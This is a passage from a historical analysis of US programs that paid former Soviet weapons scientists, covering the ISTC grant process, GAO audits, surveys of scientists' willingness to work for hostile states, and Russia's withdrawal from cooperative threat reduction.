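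Under Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, an American national laboratory typically signed a fixed-price contract with a former Soviet institute for specific results. After three stages, an American company was supposed to take over each project and the government would stop paying, but few projects got that far.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative was much more ambitious. The Energy Department hoped to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs in ten closed cities within five to seven years, for $550 million. Congress doubted this was feasible. It provided a quarter of the $30 million the department requested for fiscal year 2000 and restricted the work to three cities.

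These programs overlapped, and several supported the same nuclear laboratories. American officials told Parrish and Robinson that having several programs gave them flexibility. But from fiscal year 1997 the Defense, Energy and State departments each had its own budget for this work, so each had a program to defend.

### One ISTC grant from proposal to audit

Germany proposed an international program to support the scientists in 1991. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia signed the ISTC agreement in November 1992, but it stalled in the Russian parliament. Opponents said that diplomatic status would give the center's staff a license to spy, and that auditors would get into highly sensitive facilities. President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, and in December the four parties agreed to start the center on a provisional basis. It opened in March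 1994.

At Arzamas-16, one group used an ISTC grant to develop a laser system for finding leaks in gas pipelines. Under the center's rules, such a project began with a proposal listing the scientists, their specialties and the expected costs. The institute could claim overhead of up to 10 percent of direct costs, not counting equipment and travel. This low ceiling suited the sponsors, who wanted the money to reach scientists.

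The Russian government then had to approve the proposal in writing. Under the founding agreement, reprinted by the National Research Council, that approval also committed the government to letting auditors in. This requirement protected Russian secrets, because a ministry could stop any project that would involve people or expose buildings it wanted to keep from outsiders. If Russia did not reply within 30 days, the center's director had to tell the board, but the project still could not go ahead.

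Next, the center sent the proposal to the member governments for review. In Washington, scientists from the national laboratories judged its technical quality, while the State, Defense and Energy departments and the arms control agency checked whether it fit American policy. A separate review looked for research that might have military uses. The reviewers also checked how many of the participants were really weapons scientists. The National Research Council says the United States required 60 percent. Alessi and Lehman describe a looser rule: weapons scientists had to be a majority if the United States paid for the whole project, but could be a smaller share if others contributed.

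The board, which met about three times a year, made the final decision. The United States, Japan and the European side all had to agree to a project, but each chose which projects to fund with its own money. Russia, which had already had the chance to reject a project, did not vote on funding.

The center and the institute then signed a contract that set the work schedule and listed the rooms, equipment and records that auditors could see. Once the work began, the center paid the scientists' salaries directly into their bank accounts, free of Russian tax. Institutes usually spent new money on overdue wages, so direct payment ensured that the money reached the people working on the project. It also kept the grant away from corrupt officials and the tax authorities.

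The center or a paying government could audit the project on 20 days' notice, and the institute had to keep its records for up to two years after the work ended. If the institute broke the contract, it might have to return the money. Under the center's statute, also reprinted by the National Research Council, the institute could close off parts of its site that had nothing to do with the project. This eased the trade-off between transparency and security but limited what an audit could prove. An auditor at Arzamas-16 could check that the laser existed and that the scientists had received their pay, but not what they did during the rest of the week.

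By mid-1998 the ISTC had committed nearly $175 million to projects involving 21,000 people, or about $8,300 each. Over an average project of 30 months, this came to roughly $280 per person per month, including equipment and overhead. A grant could easily beat an institute's $100 a month but could not compete with $5,000 from Iran, so it worked best for people who already wanted to stay.

### Who acquired a stake

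The scientists on the projects had the clearest stake in the center, since they would lose much of their income if it closed. They also gained foreign contacts and some recognition. One told the National Research Council that, in contrast to many Russian institutions, the "ISTC is not corrupt!"

Institute directors received little cash directly, but the grants helped them keep their staff. At some of the institutes the council's committee visited, the ISTC supplied between 10 and 50 percent of the budget. The director at Obolensk put the ISTC's share at 10 percent and wanted more grants. The Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research center in Moscow, depended on the ISTC for less than 2 percent of its budget and could have managed without it.

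The Ministry of Atomic Energy had the most to gain of any Russian ministry, because most of the grants from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) went to nuclear scientists. It provided the center's offices and helped find support staff. One of its officials called the ISTC "our only hope". The ministry could also block projects at its own institutes, so it got help with its payroll without giving up control of its secrets.

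The American weapons laboratories benefited too. They reviewed proposals, sent scientists to manage ISTC projects and received funding from Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Parrish and Robinson report critics' complaints that much of that program's money stayed at the American laboratories instead of going to Russia. Programs like these gave American bomb designers a reason to support cooperation with Russian ones, but could also make it more expensive.

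The Pentagon gained directly from dismantlement, which destroyed weapons that had threatened the United States. William Perry, a former defense secretary, called the program "defense by other means". But after paying the first $49 million of the American contribution to the ISTC, the Pentagon transferred responsibility for the funding to the State Department in fiscal year 1996.

Alessi and Lehman argue that the State Department ran the ISTC very well but did not fight hard enough for its budget, because the money came at the expense of embassies and diplomats. The American contribution never returned to its original $25 million a year. Alessi had been the first American member of the center's board and Lehman was its chairman, so both had an interest in a larger budget. Their explanation is still plausible, because an agency can run a program competently without losing much if the program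 shrinks.

### Subsidies for weapons institutes

Some members of Congress objected that American money was helping Russia's future military. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, reported that the ISTC had made a good start, but that most of the scientists still worked at weapons institutes. The grants did not necessarily cover all their time, so they might also be doing weapons research. Newspapers that had seen a draft of the report suggested that American money might be paying for Russian weapons.

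ISTC officials denied this, but they agreed that many grants were part-time. They said the center had never aimed to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union, only to offer other work so that scientists would be less tempted to help other countries. This was a reasonable answer to the charge that the program had failed, but it conceded much of the critics' point. A physicist could split his week between civilian research and warhead work, and the ISTC would still have achieved its main goal if he stayed in Russia.

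The National Research Council appointed a committee to examine the ISTC in 1995 and 1996. Its ten members included Lew Allen, who as a colonel at the National Reconnaissance Office in 1969 had tried to find a way to tell film capsules from warheads. The committee visited or met with people from 13 institutes that had received grants, and talked to about 100 scientists. It concluded that the ISTC had met its main objective of giving weapons scientists civilian work, and it found no evidence that grants had paid for military research.

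That finding does not show whether the grants freed Russian money for weapons. At Arzamas-16, about 50 projects supported 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time, the equivalent of 600 full-time jobs. Without the grants, the ministry might have paid these people itself, laid some off or left their wages unpaid. Directors could also move a grant recipient's regular salary to colleagues who had no grant. Whatever the effect on the budget, the grants helped a nuclear design center keep its staff together. The committee preferred part-time grants, partly because they gave more people the benefits and foreign contacts.

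The committee was more cautious about whether the ISTC had kept scientists from leaving. It knew of no one with crucial weapons expertise who had gone to a hostile country, and it called the ISTC a contributing factor. But Russia still restricted the movements of people with secret knowledge, especially in the closed cities, and most scientists wanted to stay. The committee could not measure the effect of either. It also got much of its evidence from grant recipients and institute directors, who had good reason to speak well of the ISTC. Congressional auditors and academics running surveys later looked more closely at what the recipients did.

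### Why the security services had no comparable stake

A security officer at Arzamas-16 would have seen the same grant differently from a physicist, who got a salary and American colleagues. The officer got foreign visitors, some of whom wanted to see classified areas because the equipment was there. He might take the blame if an auditor learned a secret, but he gained nothing if the audit went smoothly.

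The committee found that some people at Arzamas-16 still worried that ISTC staff from countries without nuclear weapons were using their visits to look for weapons technology. The critics in parliament had said much the same in 1993. Visitors to the closed cities had to apply months in advance, and the Ministry of Atomic Energy decided whether to let them in.

The Federal Security Service, the main domestic successor to the KGB, shared the ISTC's goal of keeping weapons knowledge in Russia. In July 1998 it shut down a program at a technical university in St. Petersburg that was training Iranian students, after American complaints that they were learning missile technology. That December it announced that it had stopped employees of a nuclear facility from stealing 18.5 kilograms of radioactive material. But it did this with its own powers and budget, and it would have kept both if the ISTC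 had closed.

The 1972 SALT agreements protected American spy satellites, so American intelligence had something to lose if the agreements collapsed. The ISTC agreement promised Russia's security services nothing similar, and it gave immunity to the foreigners they were supposed to watch. Many scientists benefited from the ISTC, but they had no authority over the security services and could not make their government stay in the program, and Russia later withdrew.

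### Former biological weapons institutes

Redirecting biologists was especially difficult. The Soviet Union had secretly violated the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. By Smithson's count, its biological weapons program employed about 65,000 people. About 40,000 of them worked in Biopreparat, a network of about 50 institutes and plants that claimed to do commercial work, and another 15,000 worked at four military facilities.

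Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992 and ordered the program to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities. American and British teams visited ten Russian sites, while Russian teams visited eight in the United States, including commercial plants, where they treated unused fermenters as a sign of a weapons program. The visits to Russia ended in 1994 amid hostility, and no Western team had entered the main military institutes.

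Grants gave outsiders access to many more sites. By March 1996 Obolensk had received five ISTC grants worth more than $900,000, for work on vaccines, pesticides and oil pollution. Members of the National Research Council's committee who went there found half-empty buildings and lawns overgrown with dandelions, and heard that many of the best scientists had left, although nobody could or would say where they had gone. Tucker and Vogel described both Obolensk and Vector, a virus research center in Siberia, as "fairly open" by 2000. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reported that more than 40 former biological weapons centers had taken part in American projects since 1995. The projects gave American officials routine access to the centers' laboratories.

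Grants probably worked better than inspections because institute directors had something to gain by letting Americans in. Grants also did not require Russia to admit anything more about its past, or American companies to open their plants in return. The military institutes at Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiev Posad had their own ministry's support and much less need for foreign grants, and they stayed closed.

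Often the same people were still in charge. General Yuri Kalinin, who had run Biopreparat since 1979, was still its head in 1999. Smithson doubted that everyone who had built the weapons program would welcome its conversion to civilian work. Someone like Kalinin might have opened his institutes because he had a change of heart, because he needed the money, or because the sensitive work had moved elsewhere.

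Even full access to a laboratory might not show whether its work was defensive or offensive. The 1972 treaty allows defensive research, which looks almost the same as offensive research until the last stages of making a weapon. A scientist who changes a bacterium to test a vaccine learns things that could also help someone defeat the vaccine. Some critics therefore opposed paying for any research on dangerous pathogens. Tucker and Vogel replied that the research would probably continue anyway, and that Americans could at least monitor it if they took part. That is a good argument for the grants to Obolensk, but it does not apply to institutes where no Americans worked.

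Biologists also received relatively little of the money. In 1995 only 7 percent of the scientists on ISTC projects had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the National Research Council considered far too few for the size of the threat. Smithson traces the imbalance to the early 1990s, when officials assumed that biological expertise was common worldwide and nuclear expertise was rare. According to Tucker and Vogel, about 13 percent of ISTC grants from 1994 through 1998 went to biology and 3 percent to chemistry. In 1999 the United States added $10 million for biologists, including those at Obolensk and Vector.

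## 1999–2007: Audits and surveys of the scientist programs

In February 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that had already questioned the ISTC, examined the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) also covered the new Nuclear Cities Initiative. The auditors investigated 79 projects and 15 defense institutes in Russia. According to a short notice about the audit, Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, they found that one program had spent 63 percent of its money in the United States and done more for the Energy Department's laboratories than for Russian scientists. They also contended that some of the scientists had continued to help weapons programs in Russia and other countries.

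Leonard Spector, responding for the Energy Department, said the people running the programs had been particularly sensitive to possible conflicts of this kind, the Jamestown Foundation reported. In April, GAO told Congress that the department might also have given Russian scientists dual-use information, which has both civilian and military applications.

The department then limited the American laboratories to 35 percent of each project's funding, stopped paying for basic research and began sending money directly to the scientists. Congress went further and prohibited payments to anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction. It also prohibited payments to scientists who were still developing chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them. As GAO later described the law, this second ban did not mention nuclear weapons, so part-time warhead designers remained eligible.

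### Who received the money

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, examined the program again in 2006 and 2007. The Energy Department had spent about $309 million on it since 1994 and said it had supplemented the salaries of more than 16,770 people. GAO's auditors selected 207 of the program's 929 projects for *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). Of these, 56 were inactive or had not yet paid anyone, and another 54 were too old or lacked reliable records. The remaining 97 projects had paid 6,453 people a total of $25.1 million. The last column of the table shows the average payment per person.

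| Group | People | Share of people | Money received | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
| Everyone else | 2,981 | 46% | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| Born in 1970 or later (also counted above) | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million | $3,700 |

The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Officials at five laboratories thought the target was 50 percent, and one at another laboratory had never heard of a minimum. Spending was somewhat better targeted than staffing, since about 60 percent of the money went to people who did not deny having weapons experience.

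The figures depend on what the scientists said about themselves. Each participant declared his or her weapons experience on a payment form, and the institute's director and then a government ministry certified it. Some weapons scientists may not have declared theirs. Three laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law prohibited asking participants about their backgrounds. When Pentagon auditors reported in 2005 that 90 percent of the people on one biological detection project lacked weapons experience, laboratory officials replied that the participants had orders not to discuss it. GAO was skeptical because the payment records showed that nothing had prevented the participants from declaring their experience.

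American officials could also be too lenient about who qualified for funding. An official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists. The Russian project leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work, and the department canceled the project. On another project, the department reviewed a list of 27 people, but the program eventually paid 152.

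The 972 younger participants were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defended paying younger scientists because one generation can pass weapons expertise to the next. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify continuing the program indefinitely. If an institute still does weapons work, helping it hire young physicists may also replenish the workforce that redirection was supposed to shrink.

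### Counting jobs

The program's long-term aim was to create private-sector jobs, and the department reported 2,790 by April 2007. An association of American companies collected the numbers by surveying its members, and nobody audited the answers. One company official estimated the jobs by dividing his firm's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer in its Moscow office. GAO checked 48 of the 50 projects behind the total.

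| Reported jobs | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| 2,790 in all | 898 were part-time, and an arithmetic error had added 10 |
| 510 from research on thorium reactor fuel | A separate Energy Department contract had supported over 400; no more than 12 people were still doing related work |
| 350 from making radioisotopes | The institute could confirm no more than 160, mostly part-time |
| 250 at two institutes | At the one GAO visited, production had not started and no scientist had a new job |

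The Energy Department agreed with eight of GAO's eleven recommendations, including better checks on scientists' backgrounds and better data on jobs. It rejected the most important one, to reassess whether the program was still needed, saying it had already done so in 2004 and 2006. GAO replied that those reviews had covered all of the department's work with weapons scientists, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had since ended.

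The department also complained that GAO had based its criticism on projects chosen by judgment instead of at random. The complaint was fair. GAO itself warned that the findings did not apply to the program as a whole, so the share without weapons experience among all 16,770 people might be higher or lower than 54 percent. But department officials had admitted to GAO that the 16,770 included people with no such experience, so that figure was not a count of weapons scientists.

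### The Ball and Gerber survey

GAO could find out who had received money, but not whether the money made anyone less likely to work for Iran. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked the scientists themselves. A Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reported that one-fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state.

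The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 12 percent of respondents who had received Western grants would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The summary gives an overall figure of 21 percent, but since half the respondents had received Western grants, a simple average would be 18.5 percent.

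The sampling method probably explains the difference. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, write that they interviewed extra ISTC grant recipients and rejected applicants, then weighted the answers to match the wider population. If people with Western grants made up about 31 percent of that population, the weighted average would be 21 percent.

#### Selection into grants

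Ball told her audience that the programs work. But scientists who already wanted to stay in Russia may have been more likely to apply for Western grants and to win them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 percent of "settled" scientists and 30 percent of "restless" ones would consider going to work in a rogue state, and that a grant changes nobody's mind. If 90 percent of grant recipients are settled, but only 25 percent of other scientists are, then 12 percent of recipients and 25 percent of the others would consider going. The survey results would be the same even though the grants had no effect.

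The survey recorded some traits that could account for part of the gap. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while past weapons research made no difference. Statistical controls can adjust for traits like age or sex, but not for those the interviewers didn't measure, such as attachment to home. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group than scientists in general, because they too had wanted a grant. They made up 12 percent of the respondents, or about 70 people, but the lecture's 25 percent combines them with people who had never applied.

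*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a February 2005 conference paper based on the same survey, reports that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in a rogue state. This is the best evidence that Western grants had a real effect. If Western grantees were less willing only because capable and ambitious people win grants, Russian grantees should have been less willing too. Western grants might still attract a particular kind of scientist, perhaps one who has American friends and would rather move to the United States than to a country like Iran.

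Ganguli (2011) dealt with selection more directly in a study of grants that the financier George Soros gave to scientists after the Soviet collapse. She used the program's eligibility rules to separate the effect of the money from the recipients' own qualities. Individual grants more than doubled recipients' publications and led them to stay in science. This makes it more plausible that grants change careers, though she did not study whether they kept anyone from selling weapons knowledge.

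#### People the survey missed

Ball and Gerber wanted to interview people at closed weapons institutes, but the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused. The 20 institutes they surveyed were open, did both civilian and military research, and had all received some ISTC money. In 2004 they reached 600 scientists at 11 closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews. They left those answers out of their 2008 analysis because the interviewers probably knew some of the scientists.

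A study for the Carnegie Endowment covered five nuclear cities and three missile cities. It called the chance that nuclear specialists would emigrate because of poor living standards "dangerously high", according to The Japan Times' *Sold to the highest bidder* (2001). More than 62 percent of employees there earned less than $50 a month.

Ball and Gerber's interviewers also had to replace 83 scientists who no longer worked at their institutes and 130 who were working abroad or far away. These groups might have included people who had gone to a country of concern. The scientists they did interview were answering a hypothetical question. Saying that you would consider working in North Korea is much easier than moving there, and someone who was secretly negotiating with Iran had a strong reason to deny any interest.

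The survey's sponsors also had an interest in the answer. The State Department funded the survey to evaluate the ISTC, and the ISTC supplied lists of applicants and wrote to institute directors asking them to cooperate. Respondents knew that the study was evaluating Western programs, which gave grant recipients a reason to make the grants look effective. Ball's employer ran projects under Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Gerber and Ball write that the State Department never pressed them to shape the results, and there is no sign that it did. Still, the finding that the programs worked but a fifth of scientists remained a risk suited the sponsors well, and the conference paper argued against cutting the programs back.

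Western money did not necessarily change scientists' principles. Before the survey, Gerber and Ball held four focus groups with physicists who had received ISTC funding. Two groups flatly rejected the idea that scientists are responsible for how others use their work, and one of them compared a scientist to a "prostitute" who does whatever clients pay for. The survey found a stronger sense of responsibility among scientists in general. But for physicists like those in the focus groups, grants may have worked mainly by providing income.

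### The few documented recruitments

The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. More cases should have come to light if thousands of desperate specialists had been ready to sell their knowledge. Many of those who left were presumably beyond the reach of the grants, which suggests that something else was also holding them back. In a RAND Corporation briefing, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) credited various barriers and disincentives that a simple model of supply and demand leaves out.

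*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the memoir of Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk. He wrote that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy. The ISTC did not open until two years later. The article also reports a Pentagon official's estimate that about 300 Biopreparat scientists had left the former Soviet Union. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of wanting biological weapons.

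The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign expert had given Iran important technical help. Other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute for three decades, until 1989. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) notes that he denied helping Iran's nuclear program and said his work at the institute was unrelated to nuclear weapons. If the reports are right, grants awarded through institutes could easily miss someone like him, because he had left before the programs began. Parachini and colleagues warned that retirees, technicians and administrators could also have useful knowledge.

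The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that grants prevented recruitment. It is at least as consistent with a threat that was smaller than officials feared, and other cases may be unknown because successful recruitment is kept secret.

### Money for institutes

Most congressional opponents feared that any aid would free Russia's own money for weapons of mass destruction, according to the International Reporting Project's *Nuclear Legacy*. This argument, known as the fungibility objection, is stronger the more Russia would have paid without the aid. Suppose an American program pays $100,000 in salaries at a Russian weapons institute. If the ministry was months behind on wages and would have found only $20,000 itself, the grant frees $20,000 for other purposes. If the ministry would have paid $80,000, the grant frees $80,000, even though the scientists do the same civilian research.

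The objection therefore became stronger as Russia recovered. In the mid-1990s the grants often replaced unpaid wages. By 2007 officials at 14 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said that salaries were paid regularly, that other funding had increased and that scientists were unlikely to move to countries of concern. But Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had cost only about $22 million a year on average, including the money that stayed in the United States, while Russia had more than $113 billion in a stabilization fund. The program could have had little effect on Russia's military budget, though it could affect a single institute.

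*Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) contains a working group's warning, based on official reviews and congressional hearings, that poorly monitored aid might have helped maintain Russia's weapons capabilities. GAO found evidence of something close to this, as the money helped institutes attract young scientists and keep their facilities running. At one Russian institute that had been falling apart in 1998, auditors toured a newly refurbished building with modern equipment, and officials credited both their own government and the Energy Department for the institute's recovery.

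Congress learned in 2008 that some institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2011). A physicist at such an institute might turn down a job in Tehran because of his American grant while his colleagues worked for an Iranian customer. Ball and Gerber's survey might count him as a success, but it would not show what his institute was doing.

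The evidence that grants influenced individual scientists is moderately good, at least for what the scientists said they would do. There is little evidence that grants made weapons institutes give up their old work, and some evidence that they helped the institutes survive. The same payment could have both effects, since a bomb designer who stays at his institute isn't working for Iran but can still work on Russian weapons. ISTC officials had accepted this tradeoff in the 1990s, but it was harder to justify once the institutes could pay their own staff.

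### When to stop

By 2007 a senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency had told GAO that Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists posed no proliferation risk. His government disliked being treated as a risk, but five of the 14 American companies GAO interviewed also thought the program no longer served a nonproliferation purpose in Russia.

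The State Department ended its support for institutes by "graduating" them from the ISTC and the center in Ukraine if, for example, they could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. The Energy Department had no such criteria and told GAO it did not need an exit strategy yet. It was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered graduated. One was the Kurchatov Institute, which had hardly needed the ISTC's money even in the 1990s. The Energy Department had funded six new projects there and at a related company since the institute graduated in fiscal year 2003.

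The department's targets were also out of date. It planned to support 17,000 scientists a year by 2015 and to create private-sector jobs for 11,000 by 2019. It based both numbers on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 experts were at risk, although it had acknowledged in 2006 that the number was now about 35,000. Its officials argued that the recovery was uneven and that a hostile country could still recruit particular people. This was a good reason to keep a small program for the most vulnerable institutes, but the department had only recently begun its first systematic study to identify them.

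On Ball and Gerber's side of the debate, the conference paper said the United States should stay involved until former weapons scientists were willing and able to find private funding for civilian research. By that standard, a scientist with a secure, well-paid job designing Russian warheads would never stop qualifying for support. Critics quoted in Sokolski and Riisager's book wanted projects to support themselves as soon as possible, and the working group suggested using profits from commercially successful projects to help pay for the rest. GAO recommended specific criteria for ending support and asked the department to seek a Russian contribution to any future projects in Russia.

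The program had expanded to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request. A senior Energy Department official told GAO that the expansion was a way to keep the program relevant. Libya's government was still paying its former weapons scientists, so the department concentrated on converting their facilities. By May 2007, the department had spent about $910,000 of its funds for Libya at American laboratories and $24,000 in Libya.

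Many Russian and Ukrainian institute officials still valued the grants for keeping important staff. They worried about losing those staff to the United States and Western Europe.

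## 2003–2026: Russia leaves the programs and treaty monitoring narrows

Many Russian institutes still wanted American grants in 2007, but their government was losing interest. According to GAO, the deputy head of Russia's atomic energy agency said in September 2006 that the country no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security projects. The Nuclear Cities Initiative ended the same month. The agreement behind it had lapsed in 2003 during a liability dispute, largely over who would pay if an American contractor caused an accident, and the two governments never renewed it.

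Russia left the larger programs over the next ten years. The dates in the table come from a 2020 GAO report, ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, and a presidential decree on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016).

| Arrangement | How it ended | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Russian membership in the ISTC, the center that paid weapons scientists | President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal | August 11, 2010 |
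| Nunn-Lugar umbrella agreement | Expired | June 2013 |
| Most American nuclear security work in Russia | Russia announced that it was ending the work | December 2014 |
| ISTC office in Moscow | Closed; the center moved to Astana, Kazakhstan | After July 15, 2015 |
| Agreement on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium | President Vladimir Putin suspended it | October 2016 |

### The FSB and foreign visitors

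The Federal Security Service (FSB) had distrusted the programs for years. Bukharin (2003), in *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership*, quotes Nikolay Zelenkin, deputy head of the FSB office in Sarov, the closed city once called Arzamas-16. In December 2001 Zelenkin told a local newspaper that American laboratories had hired many supposedly retired military officers to collect information about Russian nuclear sites. After each delegation left, his office reviewed the questions its members had asked. That year the FSB had turned away about ten delegations, mostly from American laboratories.

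The fear had some basis, since American technicians had reportedly hidden eavesdropping equipment in the UN inspectors' camera system in Iraq. But Zelenkin's evidence was the visitors' questions and job histories, at least in the part Bukharin quotes. These might look much the same whether the visitors were spies or were checking how a laboratory had spent American money.

Bukharin thinks the FSB's own methods made it more suspicious. Its analysts predicted how much spying to expect, and the agency judged its officers' results partly against those predictions. A worst-case prediction therefore pressured officers to find spies who might not exist. Espionage cases were also rare chances to advance a career. The FSB's director, Nikolai Patrushev, recalled that instructors at the KGB academy told students to consider themselves lucky if they ever took part in one.

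The FSB had an interest in nuclear security because it was responsible for preventing terrorist attacks on nuclear sites. Its Vympel unit tested the sites' defenses. Before an exercise in Sarov, Vympel officers set up a business offering tours of religious sites for children, moved into a nearby convent and found a river that divers could use to enter the city.

Bukharin proposed that the US Energy Department work directly with the FSB, starting with unclassified exchanges about how to run such tests and assess threats. This might have given the FSB its own stake by offering it useful information and recognition as an equal, both of which it seems to have wanted. Its senior officers said they had called for cooperation against terrorism well before September 2001, with little response from the United States. The Energy Department had sent officials to the agency's headquarters in 1994, but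 mainly to describe its program and promise that it was not a cover for spying.

Bukharin doubted that the FSB's suspicions would ever disappear, and American agencies were suspicious of the FSB too. When they told Moscow that certain Russian institutes had contacts with Iran, they held back details, fearing the FSB would warn the institutes.

In his interview, Zelenkin complained about Americans gathering information at Russian nuclear sites. His complaint does not support the very different accusation Russia made after invading Ukraine in 2022, that the Pentagon's threat reduction program had financed biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any such weapons program.

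### Why nobody in Moscow defended the ISTC

In December 2009 the Russians on the ISTC's governing board pushed hard for a statement suggesting the center had completed its mission, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010). The board agreed to say that scientists in the former Soviet Union had "regained much of their potential". Eight months later Medvedev signed the withdrawal decree without explaining it. Russia's ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the center's creation, later said "the mission has been accomplished".

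Medvedev wanted Russia out within six months, but closing the center took almost five years. The Moscow Times reported in 2011 that the center still had 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million. Russia sent its formal diplomatic note that July.

By 2009 the ISTC had given grants to 73,152 people, most of them in Russia. Some were influential. Yevgeny Avrorin was scientific director of a nuclear weapons laboratory in 1992, when he showed the American secretary of state a list of civilian products his scientists could make. In 2010 he told a government newspaper that the ISTC had "indisputably benefited Russian science" and urged the government not to abandon it. The scientists still had a stake in the center, but they did not decide whether Russia remained a member.

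The Ministry of Atomic Energy had more say, and in the 1990s one of its officials had called the ISTC "our only hope". *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (Schweitzer, 2012) reports that by 2010 the ministry's successor, the state corporation Rosatom, cared more about commercial opportunities. Some officials even called the center a competitor. Schweitzer, the center's first executive director, thinks the most decisive factor was probably that nobody in the Russian government would champion it.

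Security concerns may also have played a part. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, told The Moscow Times that the FSB and the FBI had both long worried that scientists on joint projects would reveal secrets. The FSB had also objected to foreign visitors in 2001, but the atomic energy ministry still needed the money then. Nothing on the public record shows that the FSB persuaded Medvedev to pull Russia out.

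### The end of joint nuclear security work

The Energy Department also spent more than $1 billion on fences, cameras, accounting systems and other protection for nuclear material at dozens of Russian sites. To make sure the money was spent as intended, American officials insisted on seeing each site before, during and after the work. Russia resisted at first, but it eventually opened nearly all its permanent storage sites for nuclear weapons and most of its buildings with weapons-usable material, according to Roth's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2015).

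The FSB disliked this access from the start, and other officials came to dislike it more as Russia's need for American help declined. *Reshaping U.S.–Russian Threat Reduction*, a 2002 working group report from the Carnegie Endowment and RANSAC, had already described a vicious circle in which American requests for access made Russian officials suspicious and their refusals hardened attitudes in Washington.

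In 2013 Russia refused to renew the Nunn-Lugar umbrella agreement, which had given American personnel legal protection. It argued that the agreement's terms on liability, taxes and other matters were unfair. Russia agreed to continue some of the work under a multilateral agreement on nuclear cleanup, but excluded its own Defense Ministry. That exclusion ended joint work on securing weapons at storage sites and during transport. American help with dismantling missiles and bombers also stopped, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

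The rest of the work lasted until the crisis over Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and barred Russian scientists from doing research at Energy Department laboratories. It tried to keep the nuclear security work, which served American interests. Russia then cut off most of the cooperation that the United States wanted to keep. This did not surprise Roth, because Russia had just lost the parts it valued. American help protecting its uranium gave Russia little reason to stay in the programs once it believed it could protect the uranium itself.

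On December 16, 2014, after two days of secret talks in Moscow, the United States and Russia signed a three-page declaration ending the work on January 1, 2015, according to a Boston Globe report summarized by Bellona, an environmental group. Starting in fiscal year 2015, Congress also largely prohibited the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia, although Roth notes that money left from earlier years could have paid for much more.

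The United States had planned to keep helping Russia maintain the systems until January 2018. Instead, American specialists lost access to the sites, and by 2020 they had little specific information about conditions there. Outside experts told GAO that the sites were probably still protected against intruders but probably not adequately protected against theft by employees. The Russian government refused GAO's request to interview Russian officials and people at the sites.

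In the fall of 2016, Moscow suspended the plutonium agreement and terminated two others, one on converting research reactors to less dangerous fuel and one on nuclear and energy research, according to Hecker (2016), a former director of Los Alamos who had worked with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s.

Some of the programs' results did not depend on anyone keeping a stake in them. By 2002 the programs had helped destroy more than 400 missile silos, and Russia could not undo that by leaving an agreement. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, also concludes that the West's worst fears about the Russian nuclear complex never came true. Nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon, and only limited expertise leaked out. He is defending work he helped start, and nobody can say how much of this outcome the programs caused.

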